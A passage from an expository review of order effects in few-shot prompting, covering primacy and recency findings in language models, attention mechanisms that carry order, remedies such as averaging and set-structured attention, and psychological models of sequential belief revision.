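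In the same preprint, Kim attributes 72.7% of certain failures (8 of 11) to "recency bias", but that count includes any answer copied from the wrong example, whether or not that example came last.

Kim's main experiment distinguished recognizing a kind of task from linking a particular input to its answer by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another. Copying from a prompt that matched names to foods into one that matched names to sports moved the answers toward foods in every trial. Transferring a particular pairing, such as Tim with basketball, worked in only 62% of cases. Order seems to have little effect on recognizing the task. In a version of the test with all 24 orders of four examples, Llama-2-7B always gave at least 90% of its probability to answers of the right kind. By analogy, shuffling Ana, Ben and Carla probably won't stop a model from recognizing that it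 should label acts as wrong or acceptable, but it could still affect which of the three cases most influences the label.

### Evidence that counts more when it comes first

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026) used experimental results rather than the solved examples of the studies above. It asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a certain cell type. For 256 hypotheses in each of three fields, it put one informative result in first place and in three later places in a list of ten, in turn.

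The table shows how much more weight a result has in first place than it has on average in the three later places. This advantage is measured in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two odds, so one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The last column shows how likely the model would consider a hypothesis with the result in first place, if it would consider the hypothesis 50% likely with the result in a later place. Ibis0 refers to three models that the researchers trained from Qwen3-30B to state accurate probabilities.

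| Model | Reasons before answering | Advantage of first place (decibans) | Belief with the result first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | no | +1.01 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | +0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | +0.20 | 0.51 |
| Ibis0 | no | +0.18 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| Ibis0 | yes | −0.27 | 0.48 |

Every figure except GPT-5.6 Sol's is distinguishable from zero. But the effects are small, and all four positive ones come from Qwen3-30B or a model trained from it. This is evidence of primacy in one family of models, not of a general tendency.

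The two frontier models, both from 2026, showed no primacy. Neither early nor late places had a clear advantage in GPT-5.6 Sol, while evidence in later places moved Claude Opus 5 slightly further. The researchers ran both at a high reasoning setting, and reasoning seems to reduce primacy. Turning it on lowered the advantage of the first place by about half a deciban in Qwen3-30B and in Ibis0, though the uncertainty for Qwen3-30B is large. Without running the frontier models with reasoning off, we can't tell whether their result comes from greater ability or from reasoning.

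There is even less evidence about how frontier models respond to the order of solved examples. The GPT-5.2 results above cover one earlier model and two mathematics tasks. Paruchuri and colleagues shuffled solved examples for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither they nor Chung and colleagues measured whether the first or the last example had more influence.

The evidence study also shows why it isn't enough to compare the two ends of a list. When Ibis0 answered without reasoning, its belief was as high with the result last as with it first, and lower in between, so comparing only the ends would have shown a difference of about zero. Something similar may be common in long prompts. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that models underuse material in the middle of a long context relative to its beginning and end.

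### Why both recency and primacy occur

Whether the first or last examples carry more weight probably depends on several conditions that differ between these studies, including the length of the list. In a short prompt, the last label comes just before the question, and a model can easily repeat it. In a long list, a model may stop using the items partway through, as the models in Chen and colleagues' study often did, and the early items then have the most influence.

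The form of the answer also matters. A prompt with labeled examples ends in a word that the model can copy, such as "acceptable", and this copying can produce recency. The prompts in the evidence study contained results but no verdicts, so they lacked this source of recency. Copying can't be the only source, though, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found recency on an arithmetic task. In the evidence study, the version of Ibis0 that outputs a score instead of text had by far the largest primacy effect, although it started from the same model as the others.

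Reasoning before the answer lets a model go through the list again. In the evidence study, this moved both pairs of models away from primacy, and moved Ibis0 as far as a slight preference for later evidence. It doesn't always help, because the written reasoning that Chen and colleagues examined often covered only the start of the list. The benefit may depend on whether the model returns to all of the items.

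A strong prior should make both primacy and recency effects less visible. But if the first examples create a prior that later ones must overcome, it could favor primacy. The positive scores in *Martingale Score* would fit this explanation, though they concern a model's own reasoning, not a list of examples.

If these explanations are right, a model should show recency when it is given three or four labeled cases on a question where it does not already lean strongly toward one answer, and must reply with one word. It is more likely to show primacy when it is given a long list of evidence and states a probability without reasoning. This is a guess, because each study changed many things at once. A direct test would use the same moral cases throughout and separately vary the length of the list, the form of the answer and whether the model reasons before answering.

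### A pull toward the last label or a changed rule

Suppose a model calls the borrowed calculator case "wrong" when the last label is "wrong" and "acceptable" when the last label is "acceptable". The order of the cases may have changed the model's rule, or it may have left the rule unchanged and made one word a more likely answer to any question. The second effect, a label pull, would be a much less interesting fact about how models learn morality.

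The two predict different verdicts on other probes. Suppose a learner has seen Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, gives rules A and B equal probability, and allows for 10% mistakes, as before. We can reuse the two earlier versions of the calculator case. The rules disagree about the harmless version, but the act is wrong under both when the owner has to sit an exam without the calculator. In a third version, the student has permission and causes no harm, so the act is acceptable under both.

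Before any order effect, the learner gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three probes. If a pull toward the last label doubles that label's odds, the probability of "wrong" on the first probe becomes 0.67 when "wrong" comes last and 0.33 when "acceptable" does. A change of rule would have the same effect on that probe if the probability of rule A were 0.71 when "wrong" comes last and 0.29 when "acceptable" does.

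| Probe case | Label pull: "wrong" last | Label pull: "acceptable" last | Changed rule: "wrong" last | Changed rule: "acceptable" last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission, no harm | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| No permission, harm | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Permission, no harm | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The numbers are the probability of the answer "wrong". The first probe is the best one for telling rule A from rule B, but it can't separate a label pull from a changed rule, because both change the odds by a factor of 4. The other two probes can, because the label pull changes the odds by the same factor there, while a changed rule has no effect on cases where the rules agree.

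This works only with probabilities. With a single verdict per probe, only the first probe's verdict would reverse in both cases. The solution is to add a borderline probe on an unrelated subject, such as a white lie about a haircut, that the model is undecided about without labeled cases. A label pull should reverse this verdict too, while a new rule about property should leave it unchanged. However, a reversal could also mean that the model has become stricter in general, which would affect its verdicts on both lies and calculators.

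To rule out that the model is just repeating a label from the examples, the experimenter can change the answer words. After the labeled cases, the final question could ask whether a student owes a classmate an apology, with "yes" and "no" as the options, so the model can't answer by repeating "wrong" or "acceptable". If the model learned a stricter or different rule from the cases, that rule should still affect its answer, but any pull toward the labels in the examples should largely disappear.

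No study of few-shot order appears to have separated the two explanations in this way. Several findings suggest label pull is a serious possibility. *When Context Sticks* (2026) notes that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often lowers accuracy only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples may therefore mainly show the model which labels exist and how to format an answer. A model that uses them this way learns little about any rule, so changing their order can affect little besides its choice of label word.

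Reasoning experiments by Chung and colleagues suggest something similar for short prompts. They kept all the questions and final answers in the geometry prompts but replaced every worked solution with the one from the first example, which did not fit the other problems. With 16 examples, this made no real difference to the accuracy of two Qwen3 models. With 128, their accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B, given 16 examples, scored 24% with the correct solutions supplied with the problems and 36% with solutions it had written itself that ended in wrong answers. Using its own solutions also reduced the spread in accuracy across example orders from 3.6 points to 0.7.

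Moral cases could be different. Random labels do little damage when the model can already do the task, such as recognizing a positive film review. In the calculator case, the model's prior knowledge doesn't determine whether the labeler follows rule A or rule B, so it can learn this only from the labels. Reversing all the labels would be a useful control. If the model's verdict on the harmless probe follows the reversed labels while its verdict on the white lie stays the same, the model has learned something about property from the cases, and it makes sense to ask whether their order changed what it learned.

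## Where order dependence arises inside the model, and how to reduce it

A pull toward the last label and a changed rule are different effects, but both require information about order to reach the model's final prediction. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, two mechanisms can carry this information. Position encodings are added specifically to convey order, while causal attention stops the model from reading ahead and conveys order as a side effect.

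### Position encodings

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, it updates these numbers by attention. It computes a score for each pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights, and gives each token a weighted average of information from the others. If the scores depend only on what the tokens are, shuffling the tokens reorders the results without changing them. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that such a network can't use the positions of its input tokens.

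*Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) describes two common ways to supply the missing information. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. A rotary encoding instead rotates pairs of a token's numbers by an angle proportional to its position. With $q$ for the token that looks back, $k$ for the token it looks at, and $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score is

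$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

Only the distance $n-m$ remains. A third approach, which *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) calls a decay mask, lowers each score in proportion to distance. If the score falls by 0.05 per token, a label 20 tokens before the question gets about 20 times the weight of an otherwise identical one 80 tokens before it. This builds in a recency effect. Most open models use rotary encoding instead. According to *LLM Biases* (2026), it can favor some positions over others, but not necessarily the latest or the earliest.

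### Causal attention

The causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. When Carla's case comes last, the model can use Ana's and Ben's cases to process it, but it processes theirs without any information from hers.

A toy network shows that the mask can produce an order effect by itself. The network has no position encoding, and each token gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. Its input is four labels (1 for "wrong", 0 for "acceptable") followed by a question. In the first layer, each label becomes the average of itself and the labels before it, so 1,1,0,0 becomes 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5. In the second layer, the question averages these four numbers and gets 0.79. The labels 0,0,1,1 give 0.21. The first label enters all four averages and the last enters only one, so the weights of the four labels, in order, are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, a strong primacy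 effect. With only one layer, the question would average the labels directly and get 0.5 for both orders.

Real models also get position information from the causal mask. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that causal models without positional encodings performed nearly as well as standard ones, and that one could recover a token's position from their activations. They suggest that the mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each one. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found position information even in a causal network with random weights and random inputs, and more of it in deeper layers. BERT, which has no causal mask, performs worse without its positional encodings.

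The mask still matters when a model has a rotary encoding. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured the effect of absolute position on attention scores beyond that of distance, then removed the mask. Among the first five tokens, the mask accounted for 80% of the absolute-position effect in a Qwen model, 62% in a Llama model and 49% in a Mistral model. The effect was small after the first 25 tokens, or about one labeled case. But the toy network's primacy effect has a different source. It arises because the mask determines which cases can inform the processing of which others, and the mask does this throughout the prompt.

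Ruscio and colleagues also found that many attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) direct most of their weight to the first token. Llama and Mistral models start every input with the same marker, but Qwen models don't, so the prompt's first word receives this attention instead. In one Qwen head, which word came first explained 91% of the variation in the main component of the head's output. Moving Carla's case to the front changes the first word from "Ana" to "Carla", which could affect the verdict for reasons unrelated to the case. An experimenter can prevent this by starting every prompt with the same line.

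The causal mask can affect a model's answers as well as its internal numbers. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) identifies the mask as the main reason models do worse on multiple-choice questions when the answer options come before the passage. The mask keeps the options from drawing on text that comes after them. This result is about the order of the parts within a question, not the order of solved examples.

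### Changing the position numbers

Chlon and colleagues restarted the position count at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, which shows how much of an order effect comes from the position encoding. Under a rotary encoding, the restart makes every example appear equally far from the question. They also tried giving each example a random starting position. The prompts had 16 examples, and each row below covers 64 prompts per task in 16 orders.

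| Position numbers | Unordered task: variance across orders | Unordered task: loss | First example matters: variance across orders | First example matters: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| Restarted at each example | 0.0002 | 0.636 | 0.0105 | 0.660 |
| Random start for each example | 0.0053 | 0.683 | 0.0202 | 0.379 |

The 21-fold drop in variance on the unordered task took the typical variation in the prediction from about 0.07 to 0.016. Random starting positions also hide the true order, but they didn't reduce the variance. They still put the examples at different distances from the question, so some probably still counted more than others for no good reason. A model's predictions become steadier when the examples have equal positions, but hiding the order isn't enough.

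The causal mask stayed in place throughout and may explain some of the remaining variance. In principle, the model could also have used the mask to identify the first example in the other task, but the large loss there suggests that it mostly couldn't, presumably because it had always had a positional encoding to rely on in training. For these tasks, this model does seem to get order information mainly from the encoding.

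### Whether the encoding is the cause

Chlon and colleagues claim more generally that the failure of exchangeability is "a property of the encoding a transformer is given, not of the architecture". Their evidence comes from five small four-layer networks trained on coin tosses. The variance across orders was about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ in the network without a position encoding. It was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ in the other four, which used learned absolute, sinusoidal (a fixed absolute encoding), rotary or distance-decay encodings.

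The first number was certain before training began, because the networks combined the tosses in a way that Chlon and colleagues describe as permutation-invariant when there is no encoding. A four-layer network with a causal mask generally lacks that property. Even the two-layer toy network lacks it. These networks therefore can't have processed the tosses as an ordinary language model would. The experiment shows that an encoding can introduce order dependence into a network that otherwise has none. It didn't test whether removing the encoding from a causal language model would remove the dependence, and the findings of Haviv and colleagues suggest that it wouldn't.

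The small networks' variance of $10^{-6}$ means that their predictions typically varied by 0.001 across orders. In Qwen2.5-7B, the variance on a similar task was about 5,000 times larger. Having a positional encoding therefore doesn't make a network depend much on order. The small networks learned only from coin tosses, whose order is meaningless, while Qwen learned from ordinary text, where order matters a great deal.

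Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, give further evidence that training data matter. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models gave extra attention to the nearest and most distant tokens, while attention in the scrambled-text models generally declined with distance. All the models had the same basic design, so the difference must come from the text. Separating the causes properly would require training causal models with and without positional encodings, on both ordered and shuffled examples, and then testing them all on the same reordered prompts.

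Chlon and colleagues also analyze a simplified learner whose prediction depends on order only through the positions of the 1s. The upper limit on its order effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If nothing else changed, the limit would be about nine times higher for four balanced labels than for 256. The coin results may therefore understate how large an order effect an encoding can cause in a prompt with only a few moral cases.

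### A circuit that favors late examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences from examples. The labels were mostly arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. The main steps are:

1. In the middle layers, attention heads copy the class of each example sentence to the token of the label that follows it. That token then holds both the class and the label.
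2. At the new sentence, other heads compute its class.
3. About ninety "reader" heads find the labels attached to the same class and copy them toward the answer.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the probability of whichever label came last.

Gao and Gao established these steps by copying internal activity between nearly identical prompts and by disabling groups of heads. As a control, they disabled random groups of heads of the same size.

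The readers give later examples more weight. In Qwen3-4B, their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, so the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. The brakes counteract this bias. Without them, the model favors whichever label came last, and its average preference for the correct label rises by 1.39 nats. With twelve examples and the brakes intact, shuffling the examples left the average preference unchanged.

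Despite that average, shuffling changed the preference by more than one nat, a factor of 2.7 in the odds, on half of the prompts. The average preference for the correct label was only 0.68 nats, so many of these changes could reverse the answer. The brakes balance the readers across many prompts, but not necessarily on any particular one.

Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes, because favoring recent examples should reduce accuracy there. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on such prompts and another on prompts with few examples, for 400 steps each. Disabling the brakes afterward raised the preference by 1.32 and 1.44 nats, about as much as in the original model. But disabling the readers did about three times as much damage as before fine-tuning, in both copies. It remains unclear what kind of training produces the brakes.

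If a model judged moral cases this way, the borrowed calculator would match the cases of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev equally well, with two labels on each side. If the readers' attention rose toward later examples as steeply across four cases as across twelve, the "wrong" labels would get 36% to 42% of the attention in the order 1,1,0,0 and 58% to 64% in the order 0,0,1,1. When the labels are tied, even a fairly small rise in attention can therefore determine the verdict, unless the brakes cancel it exactly.

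Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule. In a model like this, the induced rule would lie in the features it uses to match a new case to the old ones. A model that matched only on permission would treat the harmless and harmful versions of the calculator case alike, as rule A does. These findings may not extend to larger models or to moral cases. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but they didn't study larger ones, and the task was sorting short sentences into classes. Labels such as "wrong" and "acceptable" may also affect the result, because when Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", nearly half of the model's preference followed the words' meanings instead of the examples.

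### Averaging over orders

The simplest remedy is to average over different orders, which requires no change to the model. The experimenter presents the same cases in several orders, asks about the probe after each, averages each verdict's probability across the orders, and takes the verdict with the higher average. If the average covers every order, the result can't depend on the cases' original order. Covering every order of four cases takes 24 runs per probe, so longer lists require a random sample of orders. A sample of 16 leaves about a quarter of the original variation. The method works best if the provider reveals the model's probabilities.

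Averaging across orders removes the loss that comes from using one arbitrary order, but it leaves any error that all the orders share. In Chlon and colleagues' exam-question experiment, most of the wrong answers came from shared error that averaging did not remove.

Averaging over orders can also make a moral verdict stable but incorrect. Suppose the labeler follows rule B, under which harmless borrowing is acceptable, but the model matches cases only by whether someone asked permission. Its probability of "wrong" for the borrowed calculator might range from 0.55 to 0.85 across orders, with an average of 0.7. The averaged verdict is stable, but it is incorrect by the labeler's rule. Someone who took stability as a sign of correctness would trust the verdict more after averaging.

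Averaging can even produce a rule that the model never followed. Suppose a model condemns any use without permission, except that it exempts books in a third of the orders, tools in another third, and garden furniture in the rest. Each kind of object is exempt in only a third of the orders, so the averaged verdicts condemn all three uses, as rule A does. A study of induced rules should therefore also report the verdicts from the individual orders.

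A lower loss after averaging doesn't prove that the order was arbitrary, either. Chlon and colleagues applied the same procedure to navigation puzzles, where order has meaning. Averaging 16 versions instead of using one lowered the loss from 1.86 to 1.47, while accuracy stayed at about 65%. Averaging makes extreme probabilities more moderate, which reduces the penalty for confident mistakes whether or not the order mattered.

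### Treating the cases as a set

A more thorough remedy changes how the model receives the cases. *The Illusion of Replacement* reports that Youn and colleagues could not reliably get order-invariant behavior through prompting and formatting alone, and had to modify the positional mechanism. The toy network shows why this may not be enough, since it has no positions at all and still has a primacy effect. One way to remove both routes is to:

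1. start the position count of every labeled case at the same number,
2. block attention between different cases, so that each token draws only on its own case, and
3. let the question draw on all the cases, starting from a position that doesn't depend on their order.

In the toy network, each label then keeps its own value in the first layer, and the question gets 0.5 in every order. *Set-LLM* (2025) combines a new position encoding with a new attention mask and proves that the order of items in a set can't affect the output. When the input contains no set, its attention reduces to a standard form for ordered text. A user could therefore mark moral cases as a set and leave a chronology as a sequence, but would have to know which kind of list each one is. Leaving the chronology as a sequence avoids the harm Chlon and colleagues saw when the first example mattered.

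This gives the same answer in every order from a single run, where averaging would need 24. It can also reduce computation. In ordinary attention, the number of token pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, whereas *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023) aims for computation that grows only in proportion to the number of examples. But the method requires access to the model's internals and probably further training, since an ordinary model hasn't been trained with several cases at the same position. The model also can't compare cases until it reaches the question, so it has less opportunity to detect what matters in Carla's case if that becomes clear only by contrast with Ben's.

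Order invariance doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to infer a linear function from examples. In one version, they gave every example the same position encodings. This version did better than the ordinary transformer when the test inputs were very different from the training inputs. They acknowledge that a model can still break invariance implicitly if it processes text from left to right, so the experiment tests only half of the remedy. The order of the examples also never carried information in their task.

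Like averaging, treating the cases as an unordered set does not make the induced rule correct. A model that matches cases by the wrong feature will still do so.

### Training on shuffled examples

The third remedy keeps the ordinary design and trains the model to ignore order. A developer shuffles the solved examples in each training prompt and trains the model to give the same correct answer each time. *PEARL* (2025) adds a second network that searches for the order that gives the model the highest loss. The model trains on that order, and the two networks improve in turn. The motivation was that attacks that only reorder the examples succeed more than 80% of the time. Searching for the worst orders makes sense because random shuffling would seldom produce them in a long list.

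The developer does the extra work during training, and each later question then needs only one run, but training does not guarantee that the model will ignore order in new prompts. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on every arrangement of the answer options in two sets of exam questions greatly reduced its sensitivity to their order but did not reliably eliminate it. Chlon and colleagues had more encouraging results with small networks, which became almost insensitive to order after training on coin tosses, even with an encoding. But those networks had to learn only one task. A general-purpose model must ignore the order of some lists and respect the order of others, and training that includes only shuffled lists could make it worse at respecting order when it matters.

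Unlike averaging, training can also change which rule the model takes from the cases, because every update uses a verdict the developer regards as correct, and for moral cases the developer has to choose that verdict. If the chosen verdicts always follow rule A, the model may learn to call the borrowed calculator "wrong" whatever the order of the Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev cases, even when the prompt's writer meant rule B.

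## How people revise beliefs when evidence comes in sequence

Psychologists studied order effects in people long before anyone tested language models for them. Most of their experiments used evidence about a single claim, and a smaller number had people learn categories from examples. None of the experiments in this section involved moral cases, but they led to two different explanations for order effects in people. People may adjust a running belief in a way that gives more weight to evidence at some positions in the sequence, or they may keep too few hypotheses in mind to recover from an early mistake.

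### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published their belief-adjustment model in 1992. It assumes that a person holds one number, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and moves it up or down as each item of evidence arrives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, describe it as an "anchor-and-adjust" model, because the old belief is the anchor for the new one. With $S_k$ for the belief after item $k$, the update is

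$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

Here $s(x_k)$ is the strength of the item, $R$ is the reference point the person compares it with, and $w_k$ is a weight that depends on the current belief:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k) \le R \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k) > R \end{cases}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. The weights produce a contrast effect, in which a stronger belief loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

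Suppose the reference point is 0, strengths run from −1 to +1, and both sensitivities are 1. A person starts at 0.5 and gets an item of strength +0.5. The weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the belief rises by 0.25 to 0.75. An item of −0.5 then has a weight of 0.75 and lowers the belief by 0.375, to 0.375. If the negative item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25, and the positive item, now with a weight of 0.75, raises it to 0.625. The person ends up leaning against the claim when the negative item comes last and toward it when the positive item comes last, which is a recency effect.

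For a positive item of strength $a$ and a negative item of strength $-b$, the two final beliefs differ by $\alpha\beta ab$, whatever the starting belief. This gap is 0.25 in the example and would be 0.64 with items of +0.8 and −0.8, so the model predicts a stronger recency effect when the items conflict more strongly.

If both items are positive, their order makes no difference, because each one closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. Items of +0.5 and +0.2 move a person's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 in either order.

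To apply this model to Ana, Ben and Carla, we count each "wrong" as +0.5 and each "acceptable" as −0.5 for rule A, under which any use without permission is wrong. A person who follows the model ends with a belief of 0.44 in rule A if Carla's "acceptable" comes last and 0.81 if it comes first. The Bayesian learner from the first section ends at 0.9 in either order.

### A fixed standard or the present belief

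In these examples, the person compares each item with a fixed standard of zero, asking whether it supports the claim or counts against it. Hogarth and Einhorn call this evaluation. In what they call estimation, the person treats each item as a suggested value for the belief and moves the belief part of the way toward that value. The reference point is then the present belief, so $R = S_{k-1}$, and item strengths run from 0 to 1. If we also hold the weight constant at 0.3, we get exactly the forgetting learner of the reordering tests.

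Under estimation, order can matter even when all the evidence points the same way. Suppose two items suggest values of 0.9 and 0.6, both above the starting belief of 0.5, and each has a weight of 0.3, so it moves the belief 30% of the way toward its value. The belief goes to 0.62 and then 0.614 if the stronger item comes first, and to 0.53 and then 0.641 if it comes last. In the first order, the mildly favorable item lowers the belief because its value of 0.6 is below the person's current belief of 0.62.

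### What the model predicts

Whether people update at every item depends on whether the experimenter asks for a judgment after each one or only at the end, and on whether the items are simple, like single adjectives, or complex, like paragraphs of testimony. The length of the series also matters. For mixed evidence, Hogarth and Einhorn predict the following.

| Series | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
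|---|---|---|
| Short, simple items | recency | primacy |
| Short, complex items | recency | recency |
| Long | pull toward primacy | pull toward primacy |

People who judge after each item show recency, for the reason given in the worked example. Someone who judges only at the end of a short, simple list can take the first item as the anchor and make a single adjustment for the rest, which gives the first item too much weight if that adjustment is too small. Complex items are hard to hold in mind together, so people work through them one at a time even when nobody asks for a running judgment, and this again produces recency. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new items as they tire or grow surer of their view.

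The model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way and people evaluate it one item at a time. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) derives this prediction for auditors, who keep revising their view of a company's accounts as they gather evidence.

### How the predictions held up

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supports the prediction about conflicting evidence. It reports significant recency with inconsistent items, and stronger recency when the items were further apart in value, as the formula for the gap implies. The recency persisted after people received training meant to help them understand the task.

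Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from order effects either. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts studied ambiguous tax questions and found that the order of evidence affected only experienced professionals, while the client's preference affected only inexperienced ones.

The best-known example of primacy comes from judgments of character. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* notes that people tend to judge someone more positively when a description lists good traits before bad ones than when the order is reversed. This fits the model's prediction for a short list of simple items with one judgment at the end.

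The usual experiment on causal learning is harder to interpret. According to the same paper, participants typically see a cause that makes an effect more likely in the first half and less likely in the second, or the reverse, so its average influence is zero. A positive final judgment after a positive first half counts as primacy. But recency may be the correct response for participants who conclude that the relation changed halfway through, as it was for the learner who thought the community's standard might change.

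A simpler possible explanation for recency is that people give their earlier beliefs too little weight when they apply Bayes' rule. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models this with one weight on the prior and another on the new evidence. Only the weight on the prior makes order matter, because a person who exaggerates every new item by the same factor reaches the same final belief in any order. With a prior weight of one half, the model is the learner from the first section that halved its old evidence at each update.

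One-sided evidence of unequal strength could help distinguish this explanation from Hogarth and Einhorn's. Suppose two items favor a claim by 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. A learner that starts from even odds and halves its old log-odds before adding each item gives the claim a final probability of 0.90 if the stronger item comes first and 0.94 if it comes last. The belief-adjustment model with a fixed standard predicts no difference. However, a recency effect would not rule out their model, because its estimation version also predicts one.

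### When favorable evidence lowers a belief

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea of a fixed standard more directly, using a game they call the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who decides whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and the judge knows this.

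Suppose a contestant who wants the judge to answer "longer" shows one of five sticks, and it is 6 inches long. Taken at face value, the stick is weak evidence for "longer". But if the contestant would have shown the longest stick available, the other four must be 6 inches or less. Before playing the judge, the 723 participants said which stick they expected each contestant to show. About two thirds expected the strongest evidence, and a weak stick lowered their average belief in the contestant's claim to 34.7, where 50 was neutral. The remaining third averaged 50.1.

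The simplest belief-adjustment model can't produce this result, because its standard is zero, so a favorable item always raises the belief. A version with an adjustable minimum standard fitted much better. A model in which the judge reasons about the contestant's motives fitted best, but its advantage over the adjustable-standard version was small compared with the uncertainty.

These results come from the first stick alone, so they are not an order effect. They show that people's response to an item depends on how they think someone chose it, which could also be true of labeled cases in a list. A student who expects a teacher to start with the clearest wrong act may draw a surprising conclusion if the first example is only about borrowing an umbrella.

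### Learning categories from examples

Learning a moral rule from labeled cases is more like learning a category from examples than weighing evidence about one claim. The 2010 paper *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* studied a fairly similar task. In its three experiments, participants classified planes as hostile or commercial. On each trial they saw two clues in sequence, the plane's route and its identification. They then chose a category, stated how sure they were, and learned the right answer, which made the plane a labeled example.

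Participants showed recency in both their beliefs and their classifications, despite the feedback. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* also found that people's beliefs in a tactical decision task depended on order, even after they had correctly learned most of the frequencies, so not knowing the frequencies can't have been the whole cause. The evidence on familiarity is mixed, however. *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference*, which explains order effects with the mathematics of quantum probability, found that ordinary probability models described people better as they became used to a task.

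In the plane experiments, the order of two clues about one plane mattered. That order is like the order of considerations within a single moral case. The experiments don't show whether people would have learned a different category if the labeled planes had come in another order.

*Putting the psychology back into psychological models* examines how people learn how varied a category is. In its model, a learner keeps running estimates of each category's average and spread, and corrects them according to how far each new member is from what the learner expected. The paper confirmed a prediction about the order of a category's members that a rational analysis had not produced.

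The order of examples can change how varied a category seems. As a toy example, suppose a learner starts with an average of 0, moves it halfway toward each new value, and estimates the spread from its squared errors. If the values come as 0, 0, 10, 10, the errors are 0, 0, 10 and 5, and the average squared error is about 31. If the same values alternate as 0, 10, 0, 10, the errors are 0, 10, 5 and 7.5 in size, and the average squared error rises to about 45. A person who learned "wrong" this way from alternating minor and serious acts might take it to cover a wider range than someone who saw the minor ones first.

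### Learners that keep only a few hypotheses

A learner can also show order effects while aiming for an answer that doesn't depend on order. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) starts with psychologist John Anderson's Bayesian model of categorization, in which the learner sorts items into groups without knowing in advance how many there are. In one version of the model's prior, the $n$th item starts a new group with probability $1/n$ and otherwise joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size.

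Under this prior, the order in which items arrive does not affect the probability of a grouping. Suppose Ana and Ben are grouped together and Carla is alone. If they arrive in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, then Ben joins Ana with probability 1/2 and Carla starts a new group with probability 1/3, so the grouping has probability 1/6. If Carla arrives first, followed by Ana and Ben, then Ana starts a new group with probability 1/2 and Ben joins her with probability 1/3, which again gives 1/6.

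The difficulty is the number of groupings. Three items have only 5, but ten have 115,975, and an exact Bayesian would have to consider all of them. A particle filter keeps a small sample instead:

1. The learner holds a fixed number of complete hypotheses, called particles. Here each particle is one way of grouping the items so far.
2. When a new item arrives, the learner lists the ways of adding it to each particle's grouping and calculates how probable each result is.
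3. It draws a new set of particles at random according to these probabilities and drops the rest.

If no particle contains a certain grouping of the early items, the learner can never recover that grouping, however well it fits later items. Sanborn and colleagues compare this to being led down a garden path. A learner with more particles is less likely to lose an important grouping, and with infinitely many particles, the order effect disappears.

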